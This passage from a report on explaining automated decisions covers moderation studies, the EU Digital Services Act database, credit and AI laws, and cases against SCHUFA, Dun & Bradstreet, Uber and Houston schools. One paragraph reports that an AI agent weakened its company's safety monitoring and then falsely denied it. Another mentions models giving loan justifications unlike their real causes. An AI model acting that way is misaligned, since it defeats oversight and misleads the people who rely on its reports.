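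Showing staff what their colleagues decided can spread mistakes as well as knowledge. A loan officer who reads that three others ignored a missed payment in March because a fault at one bank had caused it learns something that no feature attribution contains. But if the first officer was wrong about the fault and the other two copied the decision, the three notes are no better evidence than one. Showing the outcome of each case, once it is known, would help.

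### Explaining as shared work

Coworkers often divide the job of making sense of an AI system. Ehsan and colleagues also describe a prototype that analysed patients' Facebook data, with their consent, for signs of worsening mental health. Clinicians who tried it wanted to know how other members of a patient's treatment team had used the results. If a psychiatrist had disregarded a warning sign, the therapist needed to know why, and only the psychiatrist could explain that decision.

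*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) draws on two case studies of predictive maintenance, in which AI estimates when equipment will need repair. Specialists interpreted the output together, so explaining a warning partly meant deciding who should take part in the discussion. They also adapted their workflows and refined the rules for improving the system.

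Herrmann derives ten ways of organising such work and presents them as options rather than proven best practice. They differ in how much effort they take, and managers have to be persuaded that the effort is worthwhile. Herrmann also notes that staff follow official rules only as far as the rules fit everyday habits. A manual that requires two specialists to discuss every warning may therefore have little effect on a night shift with only one.

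An AI system's own account of what it did needs checking against independent records. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

### Reasons for millions of removed posts

Online platforms explain far more decisions than hotlines or banks do, and they rarely have time to discuss them with users. On Reddit, a network of discussion communities, moderators and automated tools remove about a fifth of all posts. They explain only some removals, so researchers can compare what users do afterwards with and without an explanation.

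Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, used a sample of 32 million posts to link explanations to users' later posts and removals. The explanations often taught people the community's social norms. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise the main finding as better adherence to the rules. Jhaver and colleagues conclude that educating users can work better for a community than punishing them.

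Even a study of 32 million posts can't rule out that moderators explain removals mainly to people who would have behaved better anyway. Suppose moderators remove posts by 100 newcomers and 100 spammers, and explanations have no effect. They later remove the next post of 20% of the newcomers and 80% of the spammers. If they had explained the first removal mainly to newcomers, people who received explanations would have their next post removed less often, even though the explanations made no difference.

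| | Newcomers | Spammers | Next post removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an explanation | 80 | 20 | 32% |
| Received none | 20 | 80 | 68% |

Explanations seem to have cut later removals by more than half, although they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences, such as length of membership, but cannot easily adjust for whether the person meant well.

For the companion paper *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 users a few hours after a removal. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to post again. These users had suffered a real loss, though minor, unlike the people who imagined losing in court. But the survey has the same problem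 with comparisons, because people who read guidelines probably care more about the community to begin with.

Explanations may also influence people other than those they are addressed to. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) analysed 85.5 million posts in two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. It matched users who had seen someone else's removal explanation in June 2022 with similar users who had not. Those who had seen one went on to post and interact more. Matching makes the groups more alike, but heavy readers see more explanations and might have gone on to post more anyway.

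More posting benefits the community, and better adherence to the rules saves moderators work, though neither shows that the original removal was right. A user who learns to avoid a banned word has recourse, but a user whose harmless post a filter wrongly flagged needs a way to contest the decision.

### What platforms report under the Digital Services Act

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) summarises Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a platform that restricts someone's content or account to send a "clear and specific" statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, whether software was involved, which law or contract term the content violated and why, and how to seek redress.

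Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals for six months or more, while the database records each decision. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls this revolutionary. The volume is certainly new. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers about 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted in the first 100 days, or roughly 3.5 million a day.

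At that rate, platforms have to generate most statements from standard categories. Users may learn very little from a category, even if it is accurate. If a platform says that a long post violated its rules on "harmful speech", the writer doesn't know which sentence was the problem, and so can't easily show that it was a quotation or a joke.

According to *Record Sufficiency*, studies of the database have found that platforms differ greatly in what they submit. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to map the database's categories to the platforms' own terms and conditions. This could make the stated grounds more precise, but the language model might pick a different rule from the one the platform applied.

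Researchers can use the database to compare what different platforms say they removed, on what grounds and with how much automation. They generally can't check whether a reason was correct, because the record doesn't include the post. The database also omits everything that platforms left online, so researchers can't use it to tell whether platforms remove a larger share of posts in one language than in another. The six-monthly reports provide some of the missing information. *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) notes that platforms must use them to disclose the error rates of their automated moderation and the language skills of their moderators.

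### Finding out what an explanation changes

An organisation can learn more about whether explanations improve decisions by introducing them at some sites, chosen at random, and comparing those with the rest than by comparing the months before and after. Suppose a lender with 20 branches adds notes from colleagues to its credit scores in ten branches chosen at random. The share of officers who use the score rises from 40% to 60% in those branches. In the other ten it rises from 40% to 55%, because head office has started asking about it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 20-point rise to the notes, when they account for about 5 points.

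The lender should also count how often officers accept wrong scores and reject right ones. It could test this by mixing old applications with known outcomes in with the new ones. It never learns the outcomes of applications it refused, so for those it would have to use known errors in the records.

Results from one workplace may not apply to another. Ehsan and colleagues suggest considering how much people work together, how complicated the technology and the organisation are, and what is at stake. Notes from colleagues would probably matter less to someone who works alone with an AI tool than to a sales team. Allegheny's screeners could open the family's file and ask a colleague at the next desk, while a remote contractor who sees only a score and an explanation can do neither.

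The organisations in these studies are also unusual because they gave researchers access. Allegheny County disclosed its fault and allowed outsiders to watch its staff at work, and both companies asked for help with tools that hardly anyone was using. An agency that hides its errors may also respond differently to staff who point them out, and researchers are much less likely to be able to study the effects of explanations there.

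## Laws that require explanations

A lender that would rather not explain its decisions often has no choice. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and newer laws in the EU and Colorado also cover automated decisions about jobs, housing, education and public benefits. The main duties compare as follows:

| Law | When it applies | Who explains | What they must explain | What the person can do next | Who enforces it |
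|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A lender refuses credit, with or without AI | Lender | The specific main reasons | Sue if the lender breaks the law | Federal agencies, courts |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision has serious effects | Organisation in charge of the data | The "logic involved" and the consequences | Get a human to intervene, give her view, contest the decision | Data protection authorities, courts |
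| EU consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | Lender | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing | Give her view, ask for a review | National authorities, courts |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk system has serious effects | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complain to a national authority | National authorities |
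| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | A system's output affects an important decision | Deployer | The decision and the system's role | Correct her data, ask for human review | State attorney general only |

A law's text shows what organisations must do, but not whether they do it or whether anyone benefits.

### When someone has a right to an explanation

In the US, a lender has the same duty to explain a refusal of credit whether it used a neural network, a one-line formula or a loan officer's judgment. Under the other laws, the duty to explain depends on how much a computer contributed to the decision.

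Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to information about such decisions. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026), the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender could argue that neither article applies because a loan officer looks at every score before deciding, but the ruling weakens this argument if the officer nearly always agrees with the score.

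California's rules on automated decisions, which take effect on 1 January 2027, contain a similar exemption. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches mistakes, but the people affected cannot easily check whether that happens.

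The EU's consumer credit directive, adopted in 2023, has a lower threshold for requiring an explanation. It applies whenever assessing if someone can repay involves automated processing of personal data. EU countries had to start applying the directive on 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but generally not mortgages.

Colorado's threshold is also low. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies whenever a system's output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law therefore applies even when a loan officer is involved. However, it exempts tools that people use only to summarise or organise information for human review. If a language model summarises job applications without recommending anyone, the employer does not have to provide an explanation, even if the summary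 left out a qualification that would have got a candidate an interview.

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including hiring, education, policing, migration and access to essential services. *Article 86* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on a listed system if it affects them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure.

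Article 86 applies only to the extent that people don't already have a right to an explanation under another EU law. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the consumer credit directive already provides that right. This is convincing for the loans the directive covers, but the directive doesn't cover mortgages, so someone refused one might still need Article 86.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026, the EU published amendments known as the AI Omnibus. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they postpone the rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the resulting duties, until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Most of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is in a chapter that the EU did not postpone, but it refers to "high-risk" systems, and the rules for classifying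 those systems are postponed.

A rejected job applicant could argue that the right already exists, because the list of uses is part of the law. The employer could reply that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Both readings have some basis in the text. Even if the applicant is right, she may not know that such a system was used, because deployers' duty to tell people is among the postponed rules. Until December 2027, she would be safer basing her request on the GDPR as well.

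### What the explanation has to contain

US law is the most specific about what an explanation must contain. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the adverse action notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal. It is not enough for a lender to cite its internal policies or tell an applicant that her score was too low. But the lender may name a factor without saying how that factor counted against her. It could list just "income" and "missed payments" for our applicant, so she might never learn that either a higher income or fewer missed payments would have been enough to get her the loan.

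The official commentary on Regulation B also accepts more than one method of picking the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant with all applicants or only with those who just passed. Our average applicant earns 40,000 and has missed no payments, so on the first method, income and missed payments each cost the refused applicant 10 points. Suppose that those who just pass earn 32,000 and have missed 0.4 payments on average, which gives a score of 20 + 32 − 2 = 50. Compared with them, she loses 2 points for income and 8 for missed payments:

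| Comparison group | Income | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −10 | −10 |
| Applicants who just passed | −2 | −8 |

A lender using the second method could reasonably treat missed payments as the main reason, while one using the first would have to give both reasons equal weight. Both lenders' notices could be lawful and true.

In guidance on AI published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, warned lenders that they must give specific reasons however complex their model is, and that they may not tick the closest reason on a sample form if it isn't the real one. The bureau withdrew this guidance in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The statute and Regulation B did not change, so a lender that can't find out why its model refused someone still can't give a lawful notice. But lenders can no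 longer rely on the guidance to show how the bureau reads the law, and may expect the bureau to be less strict.

Colorado may soon apply much the same principle to other kinds of decision. The state's new law requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role, but does not expressly require reasons. An employer might comply by writing, "We used software to rank applications, and yours was not in the top ten." Anyone who later reviews the decision must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the law does not expressly give the rejected applicant that information.

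In August 2026, the state proposed to close this gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require deployers to give the specific principal reasons for a decision, the person's score if it was one of those reasons, and any facts that led to an automatic refusal. Deployers would also have to disclose anything they inferred about the person and the data behind the inference. A tenant who had to pay double the usual deposit might learn that software had rated her risk of damaging the property at 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

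A deployer that can't accurately explain the main reasons for a decision would be breaking the law. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, employers could not use a hiring tool in Colorado whose supplier can't give the reasons for individual results. That could influence how suppliers build their systems more than requests from applicants would.

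Even so, the draft allows some reasons that explain little. "Credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, although it doesn't tell the applicant what score she needed. The department issued a revised draft in October, and the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules.

European lenders have less guidance on what to write. Górski points out that information about a system's "logic" could mean anything from a general account of how the bank uses AI to the formulas that produced one applicant's score. European courts have tried to balance applicants' interests against companies' trade secrets and have generally not required companies to disclose enough for people to recalculate their scores.

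### Legal reasons instead of technical ones

Górski argues that even the formula would not help most borrowers. Explanation methods mainly serve developers, while borrowers need to know what they can dispute or change. A bank that sends them a list of weights may formally comply with the law, but Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction".

The alternative starts from how judges explain their rulings. The parties expect a judge to give the relevant facts, the law and an argument that connects them to the result, not an account of her brain activity or passing thoughts. A judge who relied on an expert can't just write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks that a bank, similarly, should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score, and that borrowers are owed the kind of justification a judge gives.

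A lender that followed this advice might write to our applicant:

*We may lend only to people who are likely to repay. Our records show that you missed payments in March and April. A quarter of borrowers with your income and two recent missed payments did not repay, and we refuse loans when that share is above a tenth.*

The applicant could check the dates, ask where the lender got its figures, or argue that the limit is too strict, all without understanding SHAP. Górski thinks the consumer credit directive already supports such a letter, because it requires lenders to explain the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its logic.

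Górski cites research, some of it Górski's own, in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods. Their difficulty is a good reason not to send such output to borrowers. But in much of that research, the lawyers saw passages with the influential words marked, so it doesn't show how borrowers would respond to a plain list of reasons, let alone to the kind of letter Górski wants.

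A harder problem is that a good justification may have nothing to do with what caused the decision. Górski accepts that judges' written reasons can differ from the biases or intuitions behind their rulings. An appeal court can still decide whether the written reasons support the ruling. A refused borrower can't easily check a lender's letter this way, because the lender holds the evidence. If the lender's model marked her down for her religion, a well-argued letter about her debts would hide this. Arcuschin and colleagues observed something close to this when language models explained their own loan decisions.

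Górski would still use technical methods. They can supply the material for a justification written by a person, or perhaps by a language model with additional rules to keep it accurate. The applicant could receive the justification, and an auditor could check it against the technical evidence. Without that check, a lender could meet Górski's standard with a persuasive justification that the evidence doesn't support.

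### Human review and its critics

An applicant refused credit has few options after receiving the federal notice. If the refusal was based on a credit report, she can dispute errors with the agency that produced it, but the lender doesn't have to reconsider her application. Under the GDPR, someone subject to a solely automated decision can usually get a person to intervene and can contest the result. The consumer credit directive lets applicants give their view and ask for a review. With some exceptions, California requires businesses to offer either a way to opt out of automated decisions or a way to appeal to a person who can overturn them.

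In Colorado, people can have false data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Our applicant could get the missed payments removed if they were someone else's, but would have to ask for a human review to get the refusal reconsidered. The deployer has to offer a review only if it is "commercially reasonable", a term the statute doesn't define. A lender with 10,000 refusals a month could claim that reviewing them would cost too much, even though few applicants might ask for a review.

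Laws also rely on people to oversee AI systems before anyone complains. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output. These rules, too, will not apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Górski notes that they mainly cover developers' duties to deployers, so an applicant cannot use them to demand anything from her lender.

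In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they fail in two ways. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, which many of the experiments on overseers support. Second, promising oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms and lets them blame frontline staff when something goes wrong. Green would require an agency to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, and to get democratic approval.

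Some newer laws set higher standards for human review. Colorado requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". Considering primary evidence is valuable, as in Allegheny, where screeners could open a family's file when a score looked wrong. But reviewers may still defer to a score even when the law tells them not to.

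Reviewing a case on request is also easier than monitoring scores continuously. An applicant who brings a bank statement showing that she paid on time gives the reviewer one fact to check and a reason to doubt the score. Green's criticism therefore applies more to officers who approve hundreds of scores a week than to appeals. Even for those officers, the criticism supports testing oversight before relying on it, but not necessarily removing them.

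Green's proposal is also hard to extend to private lenders, because no parliament or council approves their formulas. A regulator could still ask a bank to show that its loan officers catch mistakes.

### Disclosure in place of protection

Colorado's law replaced the more ambitious Colorado AI Act of 2024, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that the new law drops this duty, along with the required risk programmes and impact assessments, in favour of a "disclosure-based approach".

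According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill to replace Colorado's original AI law on 1 May 2026, and the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The original law was due to take effect on 30 June but never did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might also delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave its start date as 1 January 2027.

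Critics of this kind of change can point out that organisations no longer have to look for discrimination. Under the duty of care, the lender that approved 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would have had to take reasonable steps to prevent its system from discriminating. Under the new law, it could comply by sending accurate letters to all 110 refused applicants, without ever comparing men with women. It has to keep records for three years, but only those it needs to show that it complied, such as the version of the software it used. Applicants have to find any discrimination themselves, although each sees only their own letter.

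The main reply is that discrimination is still illegal. Neither complying with the new law nor using an automated system is a defence against a discrimination claim. Developers and deployers can both be liable, in proportion to their fault, and a contract that makes one company cover the cost of the other's discrimination is generally void. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as a shift in focus from the technology to its results. Supporters can also say that nobody ever saw the benefits of the duty of care that Colorado gave up. It might have prevented a lot of discrimination or produced a lot of paperwork.

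This reply is right about liability but barely addresses how discrimination is detected. A woman has to suspect discrimination before she can sue, and she needs figures for both sexes to show that the lender's rule affects them differently. An impact assessment might have contained those figures. Federal agencies have also become less likely to look for this evidence, because an executive order of April 2025 told them to give low priority to cases about rules that are neutral as written but have unequal effects. If a lender's formula doesn't use sex or race directly, any discrimination case it raises is most likely to be of this kind.

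Better explanations could help a little. If Colorado keeps the proposed rule on inferences, an insurer might have to tell customers that it predicted their future claims from their "geographic location". A lawyer who knows that the city's neighbourhoods are racially segregated would then have a reason to investigate possible discrimination, though she would need more evidence to win a case.

The effect of these laws also depends on enforcement. US borrowers can sue a lender that fails to give reasons, but only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's disclosure rules. Until 2030, the attorney general usually has to give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Legislators provided $46,190 for this work in the first budget year, assuming it would take two-fifths of one extra full-time job. The law will be in force for only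 half of that year.

The attorney general's office says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this promise is too vague for businesses to plan around and asks for at least twelve months to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the draft rules leave deployers too many ways to avoid responsibility. Both complaints could be justified, since careful companies can face high costs under a rule that careless ones easily evade.

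The EU's timetable could temporarily have a similar effect, although the AI Act still contains duties to manage risks and check data for bias. If Article 86 already applies, people will have had a right to explanations for 16 months before those duties begin for the listed uses. The AI Omnibus also allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias, but does not require them to.

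Laws can combine disclosure with other protections. The consumer credit directive also allows lenders to use only relevant and accurate information about a person's finances, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, requires the results to be fair, and forbids unreasonable differences in the prices people are charged.

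Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for clear information about the criteria used in solely automated decisions and for a review of those decisions, though the reviewer doesn't have to be human. If a company withholds the information as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. An auditor could then compare approval rates for men and women, which refused applicants can't do.

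## Court cases and investigations

A few people have gone to court or complained to a regulator over an automated decision, and the records show what explanation they received and what they could do with it. These disputes are not a representative sample of automated decisions. If a letter reveals an error and the applicant gets it corrected by phone, the case never reaches court, and people who never suspect an error don't sue. Looking only at court cases might therefore give the impression that explanations never work.

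People who sue are more likely than others to have the support of a union or campaign group, or the patience for a long case. Their cases show what judges accept as an explanation and how long it can take to get one, but they are not a reliable guide to how often lenders and agencies make mistakes.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sends banks, phone companies and shops a score predicting whether a person will pay. SCHUFA calculates the score by comparing the person's data with that of groups of people who had a similar profile in the past, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

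In 2018, a loan applicant whom the court papers call OQ asked SCHUFA to explain a score that had led a lender to refuse the loan. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information, while lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so OQ took the authority to court.

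If SCHUFA was right, nobody had to explain the refusal. The lender had made the decision without knowing how SCHUFA arrived at the score, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it hadn't decided anything. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for a German digital rights site, calls this "organised irresponsibility".

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a credit score, provided that the company receiving the score relies heavily on it to decide on a contract. vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, says the ruling clearly strengthened consumers' rights, because the GDPR's protections for automated decisions apply to such scores.

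The EU court interprets the law and leaves the dispute to national judges, so OQ's case went back to a court in Wiesbaden. After more than five years, OQ had won an important point of principle but had still not seen the weights. Other refused customers could benefit from the ruling only if they showed that their lender had relied heavily on the score, but they could not see how the lender made its decisions.

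### The argument over the GDPR

Lawyers had meanwhile been arguing about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it did, but Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed. Wachter and Mittelstadt soon afterwards helped to propose counterfactual explanations, which companies could offer even if the law did not require them to.

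Their reply relied on the regulation's wording and history. The GDPR mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, and recitals are introductory remarks that help interpret a law but are not binding. Legislators had considered putting the right in the binding text but left it out.

Article 15 is binding and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But Articles 13 and 14 use the same words for what organisations must tell people around the time they collect the data, when there is usually no decision to explain yet. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the phrase means a general description of the system. They also pointed out that these provisions cover only decisions that are solely automated and have serious effects, which leaves out most decisions people complain about.

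Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles interpret the same words by their purpose. They argue that the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, so information that doesn't help them do so is hardly "meaningful". Our lender could satisfy the first reading by telling every applicant that it scores income and missed payments, but the second would require it to tell this applicant how her own income and missed payments affected her score.

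Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation would be much use even if it existed. People with a grievance usually want someone to act on it, and an auditor who tests a system from outside may find more than the person affected can. This objection does not depend on what Article 15 means, so a court could not settle it by interpreting the article.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

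The EU court considered the meaning of Article 15 because an Austrian phone company had turned down a customer known as CK. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company refused because of an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's credit score was good, however, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case.

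CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, and a court eventually found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR. The company had neither given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor properly justified withholding it. The decision was final, but CK then had to get it enforced. The enforcement court didn't know exactly what information to make the company provide, so it asked the EU court.

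The EU court ruled in February 2025 that the bureau must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't meet this duty just by sending her an algorithm or a detailed account of every step in the calculation. It might do so by telling her how far different data would have changed the result, though such counterfactual explanations have limits as evidence. The commentary treats a counterfactual explanation as compulsory, but the press release says only that it could be appropriate.

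The ruling settled the main point in favour of Selbst and Powles. The court reasoned, as they had, that people need an explanation to contest a decision, and it found the right to one in the binding text of Article 15. A general leaflet about credit scoring is no longer enough. Wachter and colleagues were still correct that this right is narrow, because it applies only to decisions that legally count as serious and solely automated. The ruling did not oblige the phone company to give CK a contract.

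Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company that makes this argument must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A national law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

This is a reasonable compromise, and it stops companies from judging their own claims to secrecy. But as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* notes, it doesn't entitle consumers to receive the weights directly. CK might have to argue for access to a document that only the bureau and the judge have read. The judge would also have to decide, probably with an expert's help, whether a short summary fairly represents a complicated model.

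### How SCHUFA won and still has to explain

In October 2023, SCHUFA sent a man a letter about the data it held on him, which Pfitzer (2026) describes in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*. A table listed every score that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous year, with ratings for each type of data, such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history. The probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in scores sent to the same bank, and SCHUFA didn't explain why in the letter. It also gave him a "base score" of 20.22%.

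A man sued SCHUFA, a German credit agency, for an explanation of his credit score. A court in Chemnitz rejected this part of his claim, but the appeal court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell him how it weighted the factors that most influenced his score, and how much the score really revealed about him. SCHUFA appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. On 21 October 2026, that court set aside the order and three similar ones, and sent all four cases back to Dresden.

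SCHUFA won at the Federal Court of Justice because the Dresden court had considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man. According to the Federal Court of Justice, people have a right to an explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with them. They don't have to show that the automated decision was unlawful. But SCHUFA says it calculates the base score only for people's own information and never sends it to companies. If that is true, the court sees no right to an explanation of the man's base score of 20.22%.

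The court also made it much easier to show that a company had relied on a score. Our applicant would need to prove that SCHUFA had sent the bank her score and that the bank had turned her down around the same time. The court would then presume that the score had been decisive, and SCHUFA would have to cast doubt on that. Six German appeal courts had required more proof. Banks have a legal duty to assess customers themselves, but the court did not accept this as an answer, because the duty doesn't show how much weight banks give a score in practice.

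Where a score was decisive, the court divided what people could ask for roughly as follows:

| Information about the score | Does the GDPR require it? |
|---|---|
| How SCHUFA arrived at its rating for each type of data | Yes |
| How it weighted the types of data against each other | Yes |
| Why scores for the same person differ widely | Yes |
| The complete formula, or every step of the calculation | No |
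| How scientifically reliable the scoring model is | No |

By this standard, the 2023 letter was inadequate because it gave ratings between "++" and "–" without explaining how SCHUFA had reached them. SCHUFA could not refuse to explain them simply by saying that this would reveal a trade secret. As in the Austrian case, a court or authority would have to weigh the competing interests.

Knowing the weights could help people detect unequal treatment as well as errors. Rijo reports that the data SCHUFA groups together include date of birth and gender, and that the parties dispute how much each group of data counts. An applicant who learned that her gender had lowered her score would have good reason to consult a lawyer. The loss in the last row of the table also matters, because someone who knows every weight but has no evidence of how well the score predicts payment can't tell whether the weights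 are any good.

Hubrig argues that the court has turned a right to control one's own data into a way of limiting damage afterwards. A tenant who plans to look for a flat next year can't find out now how SCHUFA weights her data, and by the time she has a right to know, someone else may have the flat. This is a serious drawback, but the 2023 letters show that people can already get the data SCHUFA holds on them without having suffered any harm, so they can correct a false record in advance. They can't examine the weighting in advance, but they could hardly have got it changed anyway.

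Other German courts had taken different approaches. In April 2025, a regional court, LG Bayreuth (2025), ordered SCHUFA to tell a woman what her score would have been without each item of data, and held that trade secrets did not prevent this. The required disclosure resembles the queries that Huang and Grote propose. A claimant in Munich sought a general ban on calculating such scores automatically. The appeal court, OLG München (2025), announced that it intended to reject the appeal because the GDPR calls for weighing the interests in each case rather than a general ban.

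Three years after his letter, the man in the Dresden case can try again. He must reword the two requests that the court considered too vague, about which factors influenced the score "most" and what the score revealed. If he wins, SCHUFA will have to explain a method that it began replacing in spring 2026 with a new score based on twelve criteria. Future applicants gain more from the case than he has so far, because they won't have to prove what happened inside a bank.

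### Drivers whom Uber's software suspended

When Uber suspected a driver of fraud, or a driver's customer ratings were too low, its software automatically suspended the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, it could close the account permanently. Drivers then had no income from Uber, and according to the Dutch data protection authority, they got no warning.

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French privacy authority. Because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, the Dutch authority took over the case and examined events between 2018 and 2022. In August 2026, it announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law.

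*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the EU's data protection board (EDPB), describes two violations that the authority found. Uber had made fully automated decisions with serious consequences, which the GDPR generally prohibits. It had also told drivers too little about the automation. The second finding was based on Article 13, which covers what companies must tell people when they collect their data. It therefore concerned the general information that all drivers should have had, not the reasons for suspending a particular driver.

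A detailed explanation alone would not have made these suspensions lawful. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying, "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human." Human review could protect a driver better than an explanatory letter, but only if the reviewer looks at the evidence. In a separate case brought by individual drivers, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found in 2023 that human involvement in several dismissals for alleged fraud had been little more than symbolic, and it ordered Uber to explain those decisions.

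By October 2026, Uber had stopped the practices in question. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has made a final decision. The fine comes to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 complaints, but it is payable to the state, so drivers who lost a month's income in 2019 would have to claim compensation separately.

The Uber drivers' main advantage was acting together. One driver with a blocked account can't tell whether the cause is a policy or a mistake, but 171 similar complaints suggest a policy. The authority could then investigate inside the company, which no driver could have done. The available summaries of the case don't mention any driver who used an explanation from Uber to get an account back.

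### Houston's secret teacher ratings

Courts have also had to decide whether a public authority may act on a score that nobody can check. The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers with EVAAS, a program that the software company SAS owned and kept secret. EVAAS estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results compared with normal expectations. The district used the ratings to help decide whose contracts to end, and in 2012 it set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective.

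A teachers' union and several of its members sued. The US Constitution requires a public body to follow a fair procedure before taking away a job that someone has a legal claim to keep, and the teachers argued that they couldn't defend themselves against a score they had no way of checking. The district admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce their scores from the information they had. An expert for the teachers got much more access to the software during the lawsuit but couldn't reproduce the scores either.

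Correcting a mistake would have been difficult even if a teacher had found one, because the scores depended on each other. A much simplified version shows why. Suppose the program compares four teachers with their average, and has recorded the first teacher's result as 4 when it should be 8:

| Teacher | Recorded result | Score | Correct result | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −3 | 8 | 0 |
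| B | 6 | −1 | 6 | −2 |
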